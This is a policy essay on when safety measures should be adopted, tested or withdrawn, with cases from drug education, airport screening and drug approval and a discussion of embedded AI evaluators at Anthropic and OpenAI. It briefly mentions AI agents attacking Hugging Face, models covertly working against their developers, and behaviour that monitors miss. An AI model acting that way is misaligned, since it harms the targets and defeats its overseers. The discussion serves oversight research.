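A change in the funding rules put real pressure on D.A.R.E. From July 1998, the US Department of Education expected districts that used its drug-prevention grants to choose research-backed programmes. In 2001 D.A.R.E. accepted that it needed a new curriculum, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid $13.7 million to develop and test one. Sloboda and colleagues reported in 2009 that pupils who took the new course were more likely to drink and smoke than those who did not take it. The harm was concentrated among children who had not used these substances before.

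D.A.R.E. then switched to an existing course called keepin' it REAL. The main trial supporting that course was in middle schools in Phoenix, Arizona, which is limited evidence for a programme that also teaches younger children across the country. D.A.R.E. kept its organisation, police officers and brand, but the funding rule changed what the officers taught. Because the first replacement went through a large trial, people found out that it backfired before it had spread to every district.

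### Watching passengers for suspicious behaviour

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs security checks at American airports. From 2007 it expanded a programme in which specially trained officers watched the queues for signs of stress, fear or deception and picked out passengers for further questioning.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme at least three times. In 2010 it reported that the TSA had introduced the programme nationwide without first establishing a scientific basis for it. At least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports where the officers worked, but nobody knows whether those people showed any of the signs, or whether an officer was on duty when they did.

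The GAO's more thorough 2013 audit cited reviews of over 400 studies in which people who tried to tell lies from truth were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the liars in such studies are volunteers with little at stake, so this is indirect evidence about terrorists. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent body, had made a more direct test by comparing passengers whom the officers selected with passengers selected at random. The department considered the results favourable, but the GAO found serious flaws in the data and the design. By the time of the audit, the programme had cost about $900 million. The GAO recommended limiting its funding until there was evidence that it worked, and the department disagreed.

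In 2017 the GAO reviewed the TSA's revised list of 36 suspicious signs and found no valid evidence for 28 of them. The TSA was already abolishing the separate job of behaviour detection officer. The immediate cause seems to have been a staff shortage. Checkpoint queues had grown very long in 2016, and Congress told the agency to use these officers for ordinary screening. The audits may have made it easier to abolish the job, but for six years they had not been enough to bring that about. Screeners also continued to use some of the techniques.

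### What the corrections had in common

Six conditions could plausibly help a field to drop a useless measure. The three programmes had them to different degrees:

| Condition | Drug review | D.A.R.E. | Behaviour detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester with no stake in the result | Academy panels | University researchers | Government auditors |
| Access to data | Companies submitted their studies | Schools took part in trials | Auditors could examine agency records |
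| A body able to remove the measure | The FDA | Each school district | The TSA or Congress |
| Money tied to evidence | Yes, since an unproven drug lost its market | From 1998, for federal grants | No, although the GAO recommended it |
| A ready replacement | Often another drug | Other courses, of uneven quality | Ordinary screening |
| Cover for those who stop first | Strong, since the FDA made the decision | Some, since a district could cite the federal rules | Little before Congress acted |

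All three programmes continued for years after competent, independent testers had reported on them, so independent testing was evidently not enough. In the drug review, which removed by far the most products, someone had the power to withdraw a product and a rule that made missing evidence a sufficient reason to do so. The TSA could have ended its programme at any time, but it had no such rule and had defended the programme in public.

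The last condition matters most when failures are rare and terrible. A TSA official who cancelled behaviour detection could expect to be blamed for the next attack, whether or not the officers would have prevented it, whereas a doctor who stopped prescribing a drug because the FDA had withdrawn it faced no such risk.

Three cases are too few to prove which conditions are necessary, and all three ended in some kind of correction. Fields where no correction happened would be a useful comparison, but their useless measures are hard to identify because people still believe they work.

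### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies have recently made progress on the first two conditions. As late as June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this requirement. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

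In September, after AI agents from OpenAI had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

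METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for this work and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

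Two documents published on 5 November show what such access can produce. The first, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms here were looser for Anthropic, which could redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence removed. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

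The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had inside access to Anthropic and publicly contradicted it, which no safety framework had guaranteed would happen.

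*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR has few employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The November disagreement was mild, but it is some evidence that the social ties do not keep METR quiet. It does not address the point about authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those examiners.

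### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Four months, with access that OpenAI defines |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing monitors missed | One training run in the first phase |
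| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

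Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the task closest to detecting placebos, because it will check whether OpenAI's safety tests measure what they are supposed to. Transluce describes the conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce does not regard the arrangement as employee-like. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will send the full version of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

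In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

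The restrictions matter because evaluators often learn about a weak safeguard from the people who run it. An engineer who knows that nobody has read a monitoring system's alerts since August would be more likely to mention it over lunch than to write it down. But OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control information that would help competitors or attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers have long given software makers this time, and the delay does little damage if it has a fixed end.

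### What AI still lacks

The new evaluators mostly study whether models are dangerous and whether the company would notice. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. That leaves out most of the safeguards the public encounters, such as reminders that a chatbot is not human, content labels and filters on customer-service bots. Nobody has comparable access to find out whether these safeguards reduce harm.

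The drug panels could ask for controlled trials because doctors already agreed on how to run them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that research on losing control of AI has no settled methods, and that companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. If the evidence also stays secret, other researchers can't improve the methods, and standards depend on the private judgement of a few people. The lack of methods is less of a problem for ordinary safeguards. For example, an evaluator can already use a seeded test to check whether people read approval prompts.

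No outside body can do for AI safeguards what the FDA did for drugs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The published terms give evaluators a right to speak but do not oblige the company to act. They also cannot release a company from a useless safeguard that someone else requires. If METR found that a legally required notice did nothing, the legislature would still have to change the law, and a control required for a private certificate would stay until the certifier removed it.

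In AI deployment, funding depends on evidence only in some areas, such as insurance. No rule like the 1998 one on drug education requires a large buyer to pay only for safeguards backed by research. A government could adopt such a rule for the AI systems it buys for its own offices without creating a new regulator. The D.A.R.E. case suggests that it should also ask for a trial of whatever replaces a failed safeguard.

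A company can correct a safeguard quickly when it controls the safeguard itself. Anthropic tested its approval prompts, had a classifier ready to replace them and changed the default within months. It owned the data and the replacement, could make the decision alone, and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It might not have moved as fast if the test had favoured the slower and more expensive option.

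Protection from blame is the scarcest of the six, because a company that drops a useless filter before its competitors do may be blamed for the next incident. Drug makers never faced this problem, because the FDA withdrew a product from every company at once. In AI, a regulator or an insurer could offer similar protection by stating in advance that it won't penalize a company in an audit or an insurance claim for removing a safeguard because of a published trial.

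## Deciding whether to adopt, test further or withdraw

A company that is free to drop useless safeguards still has to decide whether to adopt untested ones now or wait for evidence. Lawmakers face the same choice, and researchers disagree about what they should do.

### The case for evidence first

Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* in September 2024. They argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt a "highly committal" policy, because a law based on a poor understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. That autumn, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on similar grounds.

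A measure that is easy to adopt and hard to remove should need good evidence at the start. The US government, for example, imposed password expiry as a precaution in 1985 and took forty years to prohibit it.

Supporters of evidence-based policy can act before a disaster happens. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts predictions and the experience of other industries as evidence, alongside observed harm.

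### The case against waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the available evidence is biased and that waiting doesn't correct the bias. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study easily measured problems, such as openly offensive answers, more than subtle effects on society.

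For new kinds of harm, good evidence may come too late. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and those flights made engineers overconfident. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

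Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues argue that without a legal duty to document risks, the evidence lawmakers are waiting for may therefore never exist. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by making them report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now.

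### What remains of the disagreement

The two sides are closer than they sound, since both want governments to produce evidence as well as use it. *A Path* also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence Based Approach to AI Policy*, which presents a later article by Bommasani and others, recommends that policymakers help scientists reach a consensus. The two sides differ mainly over how much governments should require before the evidence is available.

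Both also deal mostly with evidence that a risk exists, which doesn't show whether a given safeguard reduces it. For example, the bombs in Baghdad were real, but the detectors meant to find them were useless. Someone convinced that AI could help terrorists make a virus has a strong reason to look for a safeguard, but still needs evidence that a particular one works.

Process rules can be placebos too. New York City requires hiring audits, for example, but researchers found few published reports. Casper and colleagues regard the burden of some extra paperwork as practically negligible, but this leaves out the chance that a weak rule takes the place of a better one. Their 15 proposals also include labels on AI-generated content, to help investigators trace it. Labels can do that even if viewers don't notice them. If a lawmaker promises that labels will protect viewers, that claim needs its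 own test.

### What a test is worth

A simple calculation shows when it pays to wait. Suppose that a safeguard costs 2, prevents harm worth 10 if it works, and has a 30% chance of working. (The figures are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars.) If the company adopts it untested, the expected value is:

0.3 × 10 − 2 = +1.0

Now suppose that an accurate test costs 0.5. The company runs the test first and adopts the safeguard only if it works:

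0.3 × (10 − 2) − 0.5 = +1.9

The test has a 70% chance of saving the company from spending 2 on a placebo. That saving is worth 1.4 on average, and the test costs 0.5. Testing therefore leaves an average gain of 0.9, even though it doesn't make the safeguard any better.

The gain is larger if a placebo would displace something better. Suppose the company would drop a measure worth 3, such as human review, because the new safeguard seems to make it unnecessary. If the safeguard works, assume that it also does the old measure's job, so the company loses nothing by the exchange. The expected value of untested adoption is then:

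0.3 × (10 − 2) − 0.7 × (2 + 3) = −1.1

The company would do better to adopt nothing than to adopt the safeguard untested. If it tests first, the expected value is still +1.9, because it keeps the old measure whenever the safeguard fails the test. The loss from displacing the old measure therefore matters more here than the price of the safeguard or the test.

The best choice also depends on how likely the safeguard is to work. Without displacement, a company should adopt it untested if the chance is above 75%, because the test would then cost more than it saves on average. Below about 6%, even the test is a waste of money, and between these limits the company should test. With displacement, the upper limit rises to 90%. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* summarises an economic model by McCardle that has the same form: adopt above one threshold,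 reject below another and gather information in between.

Real tests make mistakes. If the test passes 80% of working safeguards and 5% of placebos, the expected value of testing first falls from 1.9 to 1.35, which is still better than adopting without a test.

### Harm during the test

While a company tests a safeguard that works, people go without its protection. Let *f* be the share of the safeguard's useful life that the test takes up, and suppose that costs and benefits are spread evenly over that life. The value of testing first becomes:

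(1 − *f*) × 2.4 − 0.5

This falls below +1.0, the value of untested adoption without displacement, once *f* exceeds 37.5%. A nine-month test is therefore too slow for any safeguard that will last less than two years. For a filter that attackers will learn to evade within six months, the test can take at most about ten weeks.

Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, propose a similar standard for drugs. Under their standard, a regulator has enough evidence when patients would lose at least as much health by waiting for more research as they would gain from it. In their invented example, a new treatment cures an estimated 65% of patients and the old one 55%, but both figures are uncertain. Another trial would keep 900 patients on the old treatment. They calculate that patients would lose about 127 years of healthy life from the delay and gain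 about 435 from better decisions afterwards, so the regulator should wait.

However, these figures include only the health lost during the two years of research. If those 900 patients permanently lost their chance of a cure, the loss would be about 790 years, and the regulator should approve the treatment at once. Someone who loses their savings to a scam during an AI trial rarely gets them back, so an evaluator should count the whole loss.

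Very large harms strengthen the precautionary case for acting early, up to a point. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and has only a 1% chance of working, but would prevent harm worth 1,000 if it did. Adopting it untested is worth about +8, which is better than testing first if the test takes more than about 15% of the safeguard's useful life. But if a placebo would displace a measure that prevents just 1% of the same harm, worth 10, the value of untested adoption falls to about −2.

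### Adopting a safeguard while testing it

A company can also adopt a safeguard straight away, test it in use and remove it if it fails. Compared with testing first, this protects people during the test if the safeguard works, and wastes money or does harm during the test if it doesn't. If the company removes a failed safeguard promptly, the difference is:

value of adopting during the test − value of testing first = *f* × value of untested adoption

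If the test takes a tenth of the safeguard's useful life, adopting the safeguard during the test is worth 1.76 and testing first is worth 1.66. With displacement, adopting during the test falls to 1.55, while testing first stays at 1.66 and becomes the better choice. So a company should adopt during the test if untested adoption would do more good than harm on average, and otherwise test first.

*A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "approval with research", where every patient can have a treatment while studies continue, from "only in research", where only people in a study can have it. "Only in research" may be better even for a treatment that looks worthwhile, if approval commits money that can't be recovered. In the example without displacement, if 1.5 of the cost of 2 goes on installation and can't be recovered,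 testing first is worth about 1.6, compared with about 0.8 for adopting during the test.

Adoption can also make the test impossible. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a proposal for evaluating robotic surgery, calls early adoption a "research killer", because companies lose interest in further evidence and a control group becomes harder to justify. Claxton and colleagues add that it may be right to reject even a free treatment, or to use it only in research, if it might do harm, and the same is true of a free warning banner.

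The calculation depends most on whether anyone will act on a bad result. In the example without displacement, testing before adoption is better if there is more than about an 8% chance that the company will keep the safeguard after a test has shown it to be a placebo. If the company is certain to keep it, testing after adoption wastes 0.5. Iraqi police used fake bomb detectors for years after tests had exposed similar devices, so it is reasonable to assume a chance above 8%.

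### How provisional approval worked for cancer drugs

Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs provisionally based on a surrogate outcome, such as a shrinking tumour, and required the maker to run a further trial. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines 90 uses of cancer drugs that the agency approved this way between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 people in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received the drugs early.

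Only 45% of these patients received a drug for a use that was shown to extend life, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. The programme still gained patients an estimated 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 uses accounted for 68% of the years gained. Provisional adoption can therefore do a lot of good even if most of what is adopted has little effect, but spending on the failures grows the longer they stay in use.

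Conditional approvals for cancer drugs have often stayed in place for a long time without confirmation. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined approvals based on trials without a control group. In the United States, 67 of these approvals were still awaiting confirmation, and 18 of those had passed the deadline for the further trial. Another 23 approvals had been withdrawn, after five years on average and ten at the longest.

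A late trial may suggest that a drug has less benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 uses that eventually won full approval, trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. But a trial that finishes on time may still measure the wrong thing. Naci and colleagues report that more than half of the provisional approvals relied on a surrogate outcome again to confirm the benefit.

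An AI regulator who copies this system should therefore change it so that approval ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it, and so that the further test measures something closer to the harm than the first test did. For example, if a company adopts a filter because of its refusal rate, measuring the refusal rate again a year later is not enough.

### A rule with three outcomes

The calculation and the drug record suggest the following rule:

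- Adopt a safeguard if good evidence shows that its benefit exceeds its cost, including the cost of anything it displaces. Also adopt it if it is so likely to work that a test would cost more than it could save.
- Adopt it provisionally if a feasible test could change the decision. Name the test, the person responsible for it and the expiry date. Restrict the safeguard to people in a trial if untested adoption would probably do more harm than good, if it would be hard to reverse, or if it would make the test impossible.
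- Withdraw it if the test rules out a worthwhile benefit, if it backfires, or if the expiry date passes without a result. Reject a new safeguard on the same grounds, or if it is too unlikely to work to be worth testing.

The expiry date should allow enough time for the test but fall before the safeguard is likely to be out of date. A defence against prompt injection may need to expire by the next model release, while a content label could reasonably have two years.

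Automatic expiry is dangerous when a safeguard targets harms so rare and severe that no trial can measure them directly. A biology classifier, for example, should not be switched off just because no trial has measured its effect on epidemics. For these safeguards, the deadline should apply to the best available substitute for direct evidence, such as an adaptive test or a laboratory study of novices. If that evidence is late too, someone who doesn't run the safeguard should decide whether to extend it, and should publish the reasons.

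### Who has to show what

The company that deploys a safeguard should have to show that it works, because the company has the usage records and can create a control group. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons from the certification of aircraft software, also makes the deployer, rather than the certifier, responsible for showing continuing validity. It recommends specifying what evidence a rule requires when the rule is written, because AI companies typically assemble that evidence only after someone questions their compliance.

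Outsiders are poorly placed to do this work. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes people suing over AI systems who need evidence to get a company's records but can't get that evidence without the records. But when a law requires a safeguard, the legislature should arrange the test, because companies can't legally switch the safeguard off. Someone who wants to remove a safeguard should only have to show that the test found no worthwhile benefit or that nobody ran the test.

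### What should trigger removal

Before the test starts, the company should write down which results will lead it to keep the safeguard, remove it or extend the test. In the example without displacement, the safeguard costs 2, so it has to prevent harm worth at least 2. The company removes it if the whole confidence interval for its benefit is below 2 and keeps it if the whole interval is above 2. If the interval includes 2, the company can extend the test once, with a larger sample.

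AI companies rarely commit this clearly. Stelling and colleagues cite a framework in which the developer may update its mitigations "if deemed necessary" after monitoring, and they ask for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is more specific. The company added classifiers and security measures to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model was dangerous enough to need them, and said it might turn them off if the model proved to be below its risk threshold. That condition depends on what the model can do, so it doesn't cover the case where the model is dangerous and a classifier doesn't work.

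*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release. If the estimated risk rises above a limit, the developer has one month to repair them, after which it may restrict access to the AI system itself. The option to restrict access is important because withdrawing a placebo safeguard leaves the original danger unchanged.

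### Removing one layer safely

Before withdrawing a safeguard, a company should find out whether the safeguard does anything useful beyond its intended purpose. An approval prompt that nobody reads may still leave a useful record. If a tested replacement exists, the company should install it before removing the old safeguard.

The company should then remove the safeguard for a small random group of low-risk accounts and leave every other layer unchanged. It needs to set a limit on extra harm above which it will restore the safeguard, and be able to restore it within hours. If harm stays below the limit, the company can extend the removal in steps. It should retest the remaining layers before removing another, in case two of them overlap. Contracts, audit lists and staff instructions also have to change, or the safeguard will return at the next audit.

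Anthropic followed part of this procedure when it replaced approval prompts in Claude Code. It changed the default for individuals and small teams first and gave the administrators of large organisations more time. Users could switch back, and their old permission rules stayed in their settings files. But the company chose the order by type of customer, so the stages can't be compared fairly. It also didn't say in its announcement what level of harm would lead it to restore the old default.

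### Verdicts on five safeguards

| Safeguard | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts for coding agents | Withdraw for routine commands where a tested classifier replaces them | Whether people catch the ambiguous actions that the classifier misses |
| Reminders that a chatbot is not human | Adopt provisionally, only within a trial | Effect on dependence and distress among regular users of AI companions |
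| Classifiers against prompt injection | Adopt provisionally, until the next model release | Success rate of new adaptive attacks, and false alarms in ordinary work |
| Safety training | Adopt provisionally, separately for each model | Conduct in situations that the model takes for real use |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Adopt provisionally | Whether labels reach altered fakes, and whether fewer people are deceived |

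New York already requires the chatbot reminders, so the trial there would compare different versions of them. None of the five mitigations has evidence as strong as that for the extra login check on individual accounts, so none is ready to be adopted unconditionally.
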